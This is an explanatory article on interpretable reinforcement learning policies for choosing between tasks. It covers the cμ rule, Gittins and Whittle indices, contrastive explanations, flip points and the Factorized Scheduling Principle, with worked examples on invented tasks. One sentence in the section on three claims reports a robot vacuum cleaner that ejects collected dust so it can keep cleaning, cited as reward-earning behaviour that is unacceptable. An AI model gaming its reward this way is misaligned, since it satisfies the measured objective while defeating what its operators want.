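# Interpretable reinforcement learning policies for choosing between tasks

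## What is a feature-based policy for choosing tasks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In many applications, the action is a choice of task, such as which waiting job a machine takes or which user a wireless base station serves. A feature-based policy makes that choice using observable features. These are measurable properties of a task or the system that the policy takes as input, such as deadline, waiting time, remaining work and queue length.

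People who work with such a system often want to know why one task went ahead of another. A policy is readable if its full decision rule is a short formula, tree or program over named features, so that people can find the answer in the rule itself. Most current systems use neural networks, which seldom allow this. Researchers therefore either learn readable policies directly or explain networks after training. Most of the evidence comes from scheduling, the study of how to order work on limited machines. In scheduling, choosing the next task is the whole decision, and engineers were writing priority formulas by hand long before anyone trained a network to do it.

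### The choice as a Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. Three invented tasks for a single worker illustrate them. Each task has an hourly cost until the worker finishes it: 6 for Task A, which takes 3 hours; 4 for Task B, which takes 1 hour; and 5 for Task C, which takes 2 hours.

The state is everything the choice may depend on, in this case the list of unfinished tasks with their costs and durations. The action is the task the worker takes up next. The transition determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. In this example, once the worker has done B, only A and C remain. The reward is a number received after each action, here the negative of the cost that the unfinished tasks built up during that action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward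 counts compared with an immediate one. In this example γ = 1, so an hour's cost counts the same whenever it occurs. As Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent does not know the transitions and rewards in advance. It has to learn from experience which policy has the highest expected return, which is the sum of discounted rewards.

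*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) models a factory in this form. Each job is a chain of operations, and an operation may run on several machines at different speeds. The state records each job's next operation, when each job becomes available and when each machine becomes free. The agent makes a decision whenever an operation ends or a new job arrives. The aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible, but the finishing time is known only at the end, which gives the agent little to learn from along the way. The reward for each action is therefore minus the amount by which it lengthened the schedule. These amounts add up to the length of the finished schedule, so an agent that maximises total reward also minimises the finishing time.

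The action value Q(s, a) rates a single choice. It is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the three tasks, with the best possible continuation, starting with B has a Q value of −55, starting with C has −58 and starting with A has −64. The best first choice is B. Q-learning, an algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes, estimates such numbers from experience by the update

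Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and α a learning rate. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Each step moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Q values rank the tasks correctly but explain little. The −55 for B includes everything that will happen to A and C. If A is removed from the list, the value of starting with B rises to −19, although nothing about B has changed.

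### Priority scores and dispatching rules

A priority score avoids this dependence on the other tasks because it is computed from one task's features. The agent does the task with the highest score next. Adding or removing other tasks doesn't change a task's score, so the same formula works for any number of tasks. Je-Gal and Lee (2026) argue in *Factorized Scheduling Principle* that a large class of scheduling problems has this structure, including problems in factories, operating systems, and recommender systems (which pick an item to display).

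A dispatching rule is a fixed formula for picking the next job. First in, first out takes the job that arrived earliest, so its score is the time since arrival. Shortest processing time first takes the job with the shortest duration. Most work remaining takes the job whose unfinished operations add up to the longest time. Suppose the three invented tasks arrived in the order A, B, C. First in, first out keeps that order, shortest processing time gives B, C, A, and most work remaining gives A, C, B.

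You can't always tell which feature a rule uses from its name. In JobShopLib, the code library behind *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the "first come, first served" function picks the operation with the earliest position in its own job's sequence, regardless of when the job arrived. Anyone who explains a choice by naming the rule should check its formula first.

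Factories widely use dispatching rules because the rules are simple, readable and fast. *RESCHED* (2026), a paper on a learned scheduler, acknowledges all this but argues that good rules take expertise to write and adapt poorly to new problems. Tang and colleagues add that the rules are short-sighted and that no single rule performs best in every shop.

### The cμ rule

Unlike those three rules, the cμ rule accounts for the cost of delay. It scores each task by c times μ, where c is the cost of keeping the task waiting for an hour and μ is the completion rate, or one divided by the expected duration. The score is therefore the waiting cost divided by the expected duration. For the invented tasks, the scores are 6/3 = 2 for A, 4/1 = 4 for B and 5/2 = 2.5 for C.

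The worker therefore does the tasks in the order B, C, A. Task B ends after 1 hour at a cost of 4, C after 3 hours at a cost of 15, and A after 6 hours at a cost of 36, for a total of 55. The order A, C, B has a total cost of 18 + 25 + 24 = 67.

| Rule (invented tasks) | Feature in the score | Order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | Time since arrival | A, B, C | 64 |
| Shortest processing time | Duration | B, C, A | 55 |
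| Most work remaining | Remaining work | A, C, B | 67 |
| cμ | Waiting cost and duration | B, C, A | 55 |

A short argument proves that no order beats the one by cμ score. Suppose the worker starts task i at time t and task j straight after it, with hourly costs cᵢ and cⱼ and durations pᵢ and pⱼ. The two tasks together cost

cᵢ (t + pᵢ) + cⱼ (t + pᵢ + pⱼ).

If they change places, they cost

cⱼ (t + pⱼ) + cᵢ (t + pᵢ + pⱼ).

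The pair occupies the same stretch of time in either order, so every other task ends when it did before. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves cⱼpᵢ − cᵢpⱼ. The swap saves money when this is positive, that is, when cⱼ/pⱼ is greater than cᵢ/pᵢ. Any order not sorted from highest score to lowest has at least one pair of neighbours with the lower score in front, and swapping that pair lowers the total. The cheapest order must therefore be sorted by score, and the order of tied tasks does not affect the total.

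Starting from the order A, C, B, swapping C and B reduces the total by 4 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 3, from 67 to 64. Swapping A and B then reduces it to 58, and swapping A and C reduces it to 55.

The proof assumes that there is one worker, all tasks are present at the start, the cost per hour is constant and no task requires another to be finished first. If durations are random and independent, expected durations can replace p when the worker finishes each task before starting the next. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) states that the rule remains optimal for a single server with constant waiting costs if jobs arrive as a Poisson process (at random, at a steady average rate), durations are exponentially distributed and the server may interrupt a job. With exponential durations, a job's expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long it has already run,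 so its score stays fixed while the server works on it.

### Gittins and Whittle indices

For most other distributions, a job's prospects change as the work goes on, so its score must change too. The Gittins index handles this case. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, define it through a simplified choice in which the agent can, at every step, either continue the task or stop and take a fixed reward g. The agent should continue if g is small and stop if g is large. The index is the value of g at which the two options are equally good.

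When one server schedules tasks to minimize average completion time and durations are known, the index is minus the remaining time, so the policy is shortest remaining time first. If only the probabilities of the durations are known, the index is minus the lowest achievable ratio of expected working time to the chance of finishing. Suppose one task needs 1 hour with probability one half and 10 hours otherwise. One hour of work gives an even chance of finishing, a ratio of 2 hours per completion, so the index is −2. A task that certainly needs 3 hours has index −3 and goes second, even though the uncertain task needs 5.5 hours on average. If the uncertain task is unfinished after the first hour, it needs 9 more, so its index falls to −9 and the worker should switch. The expected sum of the two completion times is 11 hours under this policy, against 11.5 for doing the certain task first.

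Always choosing the task with the highest Gittins index is provably optimal under strong assumptions. The agent must work on one task at a time and know the transition probabilities of each. The tasks must develop independently, and a task must not change while the agent works on another. New tasks may arrive in a Poisson stream, but Scully and Terenin note that the policy is no longer optimal with arbitrary arrivals.

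Many tasks do change while they wait. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews work on these "restless" problems, which Peter Whittle introduced in the late 1980s. Whittle imagined a subsidy for every period in which a task rests, and his index is the subsidy at which resting and working are equally good. The definition requires indexability, which means that once resting is optimal in a state, it stays optimal there as the subsidy rises. Even for indexable tasks, the index policy is in general only a heuristic, and computing the true optimum is in general intractable. Whittle conjectured that the policy approaches the optimum as the number of tasks and the number served at once grow large in a fixed proportion.

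An example from Li and colleagues shows why waiting matters. The older generalised cμ rule multiplies a job's completion rate, μ, by its current waiting cost. Suppose some jobs have no waiting cost until their deadline and a high one afterwards, while others have a steady waiting cost. The rule then gives the deadline jobs priority only once they are late. Li and colleagues derive a Whittle index, μ · E[c(t + X)], which replaces the waiting cost at the job's current age t with the expected waiting cost at a random later age. The delay X is longer on average when a class of jobs arrives nearly as fast as the server can clear it, so deadline jobs get priority earlier in a busy system. In simulations, this index outperformed the other heuristics they tested.

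### Why agents learn the rule, and how a network hides it

Each of these derivations depends on a model simple enough to solve. Je-Gal and Lee say they turned to reinforcement learning because the classical indices usually require strong modelling assumptions and few dimensions, and a new system often requires a new derivation. A learning agent doesn't need a derivation if it can try policies in a system or simulator and observe the reward.

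*On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) shows that with parallel servers the cμ rule can fail to keep queues stable, even at arrival rates that the servers have the capacity to handle. Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, simulated an example with two servers and two queues. Server 1 can serve both queues, but server 2 can serve only the second. Waiting costs 1 per job in the first queue and 3 in the second, and server 1 completes jobs from the first queue at rate 1 and from the second at rate 0.5. Its cμ scores are therefore 1 for the first queue and 1.5 for the second. The rule keeps assigning server 1 to the second queue, where it works more slowly, while jobs pile up in the first queue, which server 2 cannot serve.

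The average cost was 183.5 under the cμ rule and about 45 under three reinforcement learning methods. MaxWeight, a hand-written rule that multiplies the cμ score by the queue length, reached 44.4. Adding one observable feature to the formula therefore reduced the average cost as much as the neural networks did. In the three other queueing networks that Wang and colleagues tried, the best learned policy had an average cost about 11, 3 and 4 per cent lower than the better of the two formulas. These figures come from the best policies found during training, so they may slightly overstate how well learning performed. Learning gave a modest improvement, and its size depended on which formula was used for comparison.

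The drawback is that nobody can state the learned rule. The networks of Wang and colleagues take the lengths of all queues as input and return, for each server, a probability of serving each queue. Training first made the network imitate a one-line formula, with weights proportional to cost, completion rate and queue length, and then altered the network in whatever way lowered the average cost. For the largest system, with 27 queues and nine servers, the layer sizes imply roughly 86,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the cμ rule needs 27 scores.

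A network's size is one reason its policy is hard to interpret. Je-Gal and Lee point to another, the form of the input. When a network receives the features of all tasks as one long list, any output can depend on any entry, and no separate term shows how much a task's waiting time contributes to its priority. Because the action is a position in the list, the policy is also tied to the number and order of the tasks it trained on, and it may choose differently if the same tasks are reordered. The network may well implement a simple priority rule, but inspecting the weights will not reveal it.

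Tang and colleagues make the agent's actions readable, but not how it chooses between them. At each event, the agent selects one of ten combinations of established rules, each pairing one of five rules for picking the job with one of two for picking the machine. They report that it outperformed every single rule. An observer can say that a job went first because it was the shortest available. But a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units selects the rules, so it is hard to tell why the agent applied shortest-first at one moment and longest-first at the next.

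### The vocabulary of explanation

Saulières, in a survey of more than 250 papers, distinguishes intrinsic explanation, where the policy's form makes it understandable, from post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a policy that is not itself readable. Explanations can also be local, accounting for one choice in one state, or global, describing the policy as a whole. The cμ rule's formula is a global explanation, and the scores 4 and 2.5 are a local explanation of why B went before C. The scores are also a contrastive explanation, because they show why one task was chosen over another.

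Post-hoc explanations are often copies of the policy they explain. In distillation, a researcher trains a simpler policy to reproduce the actions of a complex one, then reads the simpler policy. Fidelity is how often a copy or an explanation agrees with the original policy. Milani and colleagues caution that even when performance and fidelity are reasonable, the explanation is the approximated model, not the original policy.

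The invented tasks show that a copy can match a worker's choices while using a different rule. An observer who has watched the cμ worker handle only A, B and C might conclude that it takes the shortest task first. A copy built on that rule ignores waiting cost but still predicts the order B, C, A, so its fidelity is 100 per cent. If the waiting cost of A rises to 15 an hour, A's score becomes 5 and the cμ worker starts with A, but the copy still starts with B. The copy's order would then cost 109, against 91 for the cμ worker's. A fidelity figure is therefore reliable only for the range of states on which it was measured.

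Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do. Applying the cμ rule to three tasks takes three divisions and a comparison, while nobody could work through the 86,000-number network with pencil and paper. Even a short formula can be hard to simulate. The Whittle index of Li and colleagues fits on a line and uses only named features, but calculating it requires averaging a cost over a random future delay, which few dispatchers could do on the shop floor.

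## What does such a policy explain about a choice between two tasks?

When somebody asks why the worker in the example started with Task B, they usually have another task in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes a passage in which the social psychologist Denis Hilton says that every why-question carries an implicit "rather than". A contrastive explanation answers the full question, such as why the worker started with B rather than A. Researchers call what happened (starting with B) the fact, and the alternative (starting with A) the foil.

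A different foil usually needs a different answer, as *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) points out. Suppose a fourth invented task, D, takes 1 hour like B but has a waiting cost of only 3. B goes ahead of A because it is shorter, even though A has a higher waiting cost. B goes ahead of D because B has the higher waiting cost; duration can't explain this choice, since both tasks take 1 hour. These answers fit the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, which *BXRL* (2026) restates: an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause in the history of P that is absent from the history of Q.

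Some questions compare two things that both happened. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes them as "why P but Q?" questions. In the earlier Gittins example, somebody may ask why the certain task has priority now but did not an hour ago. It has priority now because the uncertain task's index has since fallen below the certain task's.

The foil also has to be possible. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals, limits foils to things the agent could have done instead. If task A could not start because its material had not arrived, comparing scores would not explain why B went first.

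### How a score, a tree and a rule selector answer

With a priority score that adds up several terms, the answer is the difference between the two tasks' terms, and equal terms cancel. The cμ rule divides waiting cost by duration, so the comparison uses factors instead:

4/2 = (4/6) × (3/1).

The left side is B's score divided by A's. B's lower waiting cost counts against it, multiplying this ratio by two thirds, while its shorter duration counts in its favor, multiplying the ratio by three. B's score is therefore twice A's.

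In a decision tree, the first test that gives different results for two tasks explains why one goes before the other. Suppose a tree first tests whether a task lasts an hour or less, and gives high priority to those that do. A second test gives longer tasks medium priority if their waiting cost is at least 6, and low priority otherwise. B goes before A because B lasts no more than an hour and gets high priority, while A lasts longer and gets medium. The second test puts A ahead of C but does not affect the choice between A and B.

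*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) automates a similar comparison for classifiers. The method trains a tree to recognise the foil (the alternative class), then keeps the tests that lead to the foil but not to the fact (the class the classifier predicted). On three benchmark problems, the resulting explanations were shorter than a full list of features.

Explaining a task choice made by a rule selector, such as the scheduler of Tang and colleagues, requires explaining both why the selector picked the rule and why the rule picked the task. If the selector applies the shortest-processing-time rule, B goes first because it takes 1 hour and A takes 3. The most-work-remaining rule would have put A first, so the choice of rule determined the order. A neural network chose the rule, and its reason for doing so remains unexplained. This gap matters less when every available rule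 would have picked B, because the selector's choice doesn't affect the outcome.

### Flip points

The policy puts B before A because B's score of 4 is higher than A's score of 2. If B took longer, its score would fall. The two tasks would tie at 2 hours, and beyond that A would go first. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) defines a flip point as an input on the boundary between two outputs, where both score the same. Each entry below changes only one feature.

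| Feature changed (invented tasks) | B ties with A at | B ties with C at |
|---|---|---|
| B's duration, now 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| B's waiting cost, now 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The rival's duration, now 3 hours for A and 2 for C | 1.5 hours | 1.25 hours |
| The rival's waiting cost, now 6 for A and 5 for C | 12 | 8 |

A user learns more from a flip point than from the scores, partly because the gap between two scores depends on an arbitrary scale. Squaring every cμ score would give B 16 and A 4, but every choice would stay the same and the flip point would still be 2 hours. Because the flip point is in hours, a user can also compare it with the possible error in an estimated duration. If the dispatcher's estimate of B's duration could be 45 minutes too low, B still belongs ahead of A but perhaps not ahead of C. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend this comparison and consider an output doubtful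 when the distance from the input to the nearest flip point is smaller than the uncertainty in the input.

The same advice applies to networks that give each option a probability. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's experiments, the networks gave many wrong outputs very high probabilities, but the misclassified inputs tended to lie very close to a flip point. These networks were classifiers, so this is only indirect evidence about policies that choose tasks.

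With more than two options, their definition also requires the two tied options to score higher than all the others. If B takes 2 hours while all three tasks are waiting, B and A tie at 2, but C scores 2.5 and goes first. The worker's next task therefore changes from B to C when B's duration reaches 1.6 hours. The 2-hour threshold determines only whether B or A goes first.

When several features change together, the ties form a line, and the nearest one depends on how distance is measured. The nearest tie between B and A is at 1.8 hours and a waiting cost of 3.6 if B's duration is in hours, but at about 60 minutes and a waiting cost of 2 if it is in minutes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary therefore ask users to normalise and weight the features first. A tie still has an exact location. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the closest input with a different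 output is ill-defined for a continuous model, just as there is no shortest duration above 2 hours.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. A decision tree copies the agent's policy. To explain why the agent did not build a barracks, the method moves one feature at a time just past its threshold in the tree until the tree's output changes. In one example the agent has three barracks and the threshold is two, so the method reports that 1.99 barracks would have changed the action. Barracks come in whole numbers, so a player should read this as two.

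Some of the changes that a counterfactual explanation suggests are impossible to make. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, add that a state with features similar to the current one can still be many actions away, which makes it useless as advice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

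### Three claims in one explanation

A readable policy shows only which features determined the choice. It doesn't show why choosing on those features earns reward, or whether the reward is what people want. An explanation like "B went first because it scores 4 and A scores 2" can be mistaken for an answer to all three questions.

The cμ rule's formula lets anyone see why one task was chosen over another, but it doesn't explain why or when that choice minimises cost. With one worker, the rule gives the lowest cost, which can be proved by swapping neighbouring tasks. In the two-server network that Wang and colleagues simulated, the same formula led to much higher costs than the learned policies.

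An explanation of why a choice earns reward has to describe what happens afterwards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) calculates the expected outcome at each future step after the chosen action and after the rejected one. The waiting costs by hour for the invented tasks are as follows, assuming the best order after the first choice.

| First task | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Total |
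|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (then C, A) | 15 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 55 |
| A (then B, C) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 64 |

Starting with B saves 11 over hours 2 to 4 and loses 2 over hours 5 and 6. A reader can't see this from the scores 4 and 2. Reward decomposition methods split the total by type of reward instead of by time.

People also mention what an agent will do later when they explain its behaviour. For *Distal Explanations*, 30 participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of what the agents did. They referred most often to actions and features, then to timing, which included the agent's future actions.

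*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes why an action is a good idea from why the agent chose it, and tries to explain both. The decision tree supplies the features behind the choice, and a causal graph of the game supplies the goal. In one example, the tree alone explains an action by how many units and barracks the agent has. The combined explanation adds the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings, but omits the barracks because the method filters out features it classifies as causally irrelevant to the action. If the tree did test the number of barracks, the combined explanation adds the purpose of the choice but leaves out a feature that helped determine it.

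A domain expert who sees the rule can often supply the missing reason. A scheduling engineer who reads "waiting cost divided by duration" will probably recognise the formula, remember the swapping argument and check whether there is only one worker. This is an advantage over a network, in which the engineer would find nothing to recognise. Explanation systems also rely on expert knowledge. Gajcin and Dusparic note that an earlier StarCraft method, which *Distal Explanations* extends, used a hand-crafted causal model.

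The reply works best for rules that resemble known ones. An expert may be unable to explain an unfamiliar learned formula, or may endorse a familiar one in a system where its assumptions fail, such as one with two servers. The expert's reason is a hypothesis about the system that a proof or simulation has to confirm.

The rule shows even less about whether the reward is what people want. Someone chose the waiting costs of 6, 4 and 5. If the figure for A leaves out the harm that a delay does to a customer, the policy is still just as readable. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. A correct account of why each action earned reward would not make that behaviour acceptable.

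### Choosing the next subtask in Coffee and Mail

Coffee and Mail is a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a coffee and a letter, in either order, and take them to an office. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. Han, Dastani and Wang (2024) train two policies for it in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*. The high-level policy picks the next subtask (coffee, mail or office) from the agent's current state and the sequence of subtasks it has completed. The low-level policy picks the moves that carry out that subtask.

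The order that takes fewer steps depends on where the agent starts. From one starting position the high-level policy selects coffee, and from another it selects mail. The accompanying display shows the subtasks done so far, the current subtask and a plan for the rest.

The display shows which task the agent is pursuing, but an observer has to compare cases to work out why it chooses coffee from one position and mail from another. Nothing has been done yet in either case, so the starting position must account for the difference. An observer who can see the map will guess that distance matters, and the discount factor does make finishing in fewer steps worth more. But the display doesn't include distance, and the policy is a table of learned Q values rather than a rule about distances, so the display doesn't fully show which features determined the choice.

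When Han and colleagues removed the sequence of completed subtasks from the high-level policy's input, the policy could no longer select the best subtask. Users can therefore rely on the "done so far" part of the display to show information that the policy uses.

The plan for the rest comes from a different source, a record of every sequence of subtasks the agent completed during training, together with the reward. The display searches this record for the shortest continuation that ended in a reward. After coffee, that continuation is mail and then office, which is also the sensible choice. In a related environment, the agent must collect four packages in any order. After the first package, there are six equally short ways to continue, and the search may return one that the policy would not follow. Because the plan is drawn from past successes, it is weak evidence of what the agent will do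 next.

Another variant, called Bonus, gives a reward of 1 for each package delivered and 5 more for delivering all four, for a total of 9. Some of the methods Han and colleagues used for comparison learned to collect individual packages instead. A display that showed "office" as the next subtask after one package would describe such a policy accurately, but it would not show that the choice gives up most of the reward.

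### Choosing which policy is in force

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) make the top level of their agent the readable part. The agent plays Pac-Man, in which a player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special capsule makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers treated eating ghosts as undesirable but conveyed this to the agent only through 100 demonstration games. They generated these games with another program and added random errors to imitate human play.

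The agent has two policies. The reward policy maximises the game score, and the constraint policy follows a reward function inferred from the demonstrations. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option gives the highest reward in given circumstances, chooses which policy makes each move. Its only input is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It predicts each policy's reward as a constant plus a weight times that distance, so comparing the policies uses only four learned numbers.

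With moderate settings, the bandit learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward policy otherwise. The display therefore helps explain why Pac-Man left a scared ghost alone instead of eating it, because it shows that the constraint policy was in force. It does not explain why Pac-Man then turned left rather than right. The scheduler of Tang and colleagues is the opposite, with readable rules but an unreadable selector.

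Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the two policies themselves may not be directly interpretable. In this game, though, the reward policy rates each move by a weighted sum of named features, such as the distance to the nearest food. Someone with the weights could compare two moves term by term, but the weights would not show why those features lead to a high score later.

The researchers themselves supplied the reason for the switching, which is that the agent can't break the constraint when no ghost is scared, so it can safely pursue points. This supports the reply about domain experts, because the pattern was simple enough for people who knew the game to explain as soon as they saw it.

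Earning reward in the game is also different from doing what people want. The reward policy averaged 1,676 points a game, while the constraint policy averaged 1,269 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. The demonstrations were meant to discourage chasing ghosts, but chasing one for 200 points is still easy to explain in terms of both features and reward.

The user decides how much weight the demonstrations get by setting a number λ between 0 (only the game score counts) and 1 (only the constraint counts). The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. Gajcin and Dusparic propose explaining a policy by stating how it would differ if the agent preferred another objective, which fits this change in a whole pattern of behaviour. A user who sees only which policy is in use would not learn how close λ is to the threshold for that change.

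## Can priority be learned as a sum of readable feature effects?

Je-Gal and Lee's Factorized Scheduling Principle (FSP) learns a priority score by reinforcement learning instead of relying on a handwritten one. The score is a sum of terms that each depend on one or two features, so people can plot every term and compare two tasks term by term.

### How FSP scores tasks

FSP describes each waiting task by K features, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A task is therefore a point in a K-dimensional cube, and the state is the collection of points for all waiting tasks. Je-Gal and Lee write this as

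s̄(x) = Σₙ δ(x − xₙ),

where δ puts a spike at the features xₙ of task n. The spikes carry no task numbers, so reordering the tasks changes nothing, and the state can hold any number of them.

The score of a task with features x is

S(x) = Σₖ φₖ(xₖ) + Σₖₗ ψₖₗ(xₖ, xₗ).

Each φₖ is a curve that gives the effect of one feature. Each ψₖₗ is a surface that gives the combined effect of two features beyond the sum of their curves. Four features need four curves and at most six surfaces, few enough for a person to look through. Twenty features could need 190 surfaces, and Je-Gal and Lee acknowledge that this would make the score harder to read.

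During training, the agent picks task n with probability

π(n) = exp(S(xₙ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(S(xₘ)/τ),

a formula known as a softmax. The temperature τ sets how often the agent tries tasks with lower scores. After training, it always takes the task with the highest score.

Suppose an invented score uses urgency u (1 means due now) and remaining work w (1 means the longest task):

S = 4(u − 0.5) − 2(w − 0.5) + 4(u − 0.5)(w − 0.5).

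Task P has urgency u = 0.9 and remaining work w = 0.8, so it scores 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.48. Task Q has u = 0.6 and w = 0.2, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.88. P's score is 0.60 higher. Its greater urgency adds 1.2 to the gap, its greater remaining work subtracts 1.2, and the combination of the two adds 0.6. The softmax picks P about 65 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1.

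### Why the terms need centring

Multiplying out the invented score gives S = 2u − 4w + 4uw. The two formulas give every task the same score, but they divide P's lead differently among their terms.

| Form of the same invented score | Urgency | Remaining work | Combination | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied out | +0.60 | −2.40 | +2.40 | 0.60 |
| Centred, average urgency 0.5 | +1.20 | −1.20 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
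| Centred, average urgency 0.8 | +1.20 | −0.48 | −0.12 | 0.60 |

To rule out such ambiguity, FSP requires each curve to average zero over its feature, and each surface to average zero along each of its two features at every value of the other. Je-Gal and Lee prove that only one set of curves and surfaces then adds up to a given S. They take two sets that give the same S and average the difference over all features but one. The centred terms in the other features average to zero, so the two curves for the remaining feature must be equal. Averaging over all but two features then shows that the surfaces are equal too.

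The split still depends on how one takes the average. FSP weights all values between 0 and 1 equally, which produces the second row of the table. If the average urgency of real tasks is 0.8, centring on that average produces the third row, where the combination counts slightly against P. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, argue that the weights should follow the distribution of the real data, which is seldom known. They also show that uncentred terms can mislead, using a model of Californian house prices in which the uncentred surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean.

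Centring doesn't help when features move together. The uniqueness proof applies to a score known over the whole cube, but training covers only the feature combinations that occur. If waiting time and queue length always rise together, part of one feature's effect can move to the other's curve without changing any observed score. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, trained additive networks on simulated data with related features. Two sets of three features predicted almost equally well, with errors of 0.528 and 0.539, but only one set contained the features that directly produced the outcome. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose a training penalty on correlation between the fitted curves, but Zhang and colleagues found that the curves could still depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

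This could affect one of Je-Gal and Lee's experiments, in which a base station chooses a user to serve. A user's time since last service and amount of queued data both tend to grow until the station serves that user. The learned curve for time since service is nearly flat, but the queue curve may include some of that feature's effect.

### Two training losses and one score

FSP adjusts the curves and surfaces to reduce two losses. The first is

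L₁ = −r log π(n),

where n is the chosen task and r the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the choice more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Since r is the immediate reward, this loss ignores everything that happens later, as Je-Gal and Lee acknowledge.

The second loss brings in the future. It treats the sum of the waiting tasks' scores as the value V of the state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there (in practice, FSP uses the average instead of the sum). The loss is

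L₂ = (r + γV(s′) − V(s))²,

which is small when the value of a state matches the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The training objective is L₁ + 0.1 L₂ plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Je-Gal and Lee argue that L₁ teaches the agent to rank the tasks in front of it and L₂ keeps the scores consistent over time.

The tasks that should be done first can also be the ones that most lower a state's value. Suppose every task takes an hour, and each unfinished task incurs an hourly penalty of 5 if it is late and 1 if it is ordinary. The worker should do late tasks first, so S(late) must be greater than S(ordinary). But two late tasks incur a penalty of 10 in the first hour and 5 in the second, a return of −15, while two ordinary tasks have a return of −3. For V to rank these two states correctly, 2S(late) must be less than 2S(ordinary). No score can satisfy both conditions,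 and averaging the scores instead of summing them doesn't help.

The centring adds a second problem. S averages zero over the cube because its formula has no constant term. If the tasks are spread evenly over the cube, V is therefore close to zero on average, whatever the true return is.

Two learned curves match what the first problem would predict, although other explanations are possible. In a warehouse task, the agent chooses which item to clear, and an item that reaches capacity incurs a large penalty. The curve for stock level rises at first but dips slightly near capacity, where clearing is most urgent. In an inventory task, the agent chooses which item to restock, and the stock curve rises before it falls, so the emptiest items don't get the highest scores from that curve. Je-Gal and Lee attribute the warehouse dip to the interaction term for stock and profit margin, which raises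 the priority of well-stocked, high-margin items.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, could distinguish between these explanations. Je-Gal and Lee never remove either loss or vary the weight of 0.1, so their results don't show what each loss contributes. Their only ablation removes an irrelevant random feature from a competing method. A direct test would be to train FSP without L₂ and check whether the dip near capacity disappears.

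Keeping the value separate from the policy avoids the conflict. Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, did this for a three-stage supply chain. Their policy sets order quantities by adding up one curve per input, with no interaction terms, while an ordinary neural network estimates the value during training. The additive policy's average profit over 60 steps was about 793, compared with 730 for an ordinary network policy. Over longer runs, only the additive policy became unprofitable. Siems and colleagues suspect that the missing interactions caused this but did not test it. Although they could plot every curve, they could not tell from the policy's behaviour whether it was following stock thresholds, a schedule or some other rule.

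### What the theorems guarantee

Besides uniqueness, Je-Gal and Lee prove three results about a true score S\*. They assume that a task's expected immediate reward never falls as S\* rises, and that the other waiting tasks affect the reward only through constraints or normalisation. They also assume that S\* is smooth and that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

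One theorem states that the error in approximating S\* shrinks with the square of the resolution of the curves and surfaces, so doubling the resolution cuts the error to about a quarter. The theorem assumes that S\* consists only of one-feature and two-feature terms. FSP cannot represent an effect of three features, such as (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)(x₃ − 0.5), at any resolution.

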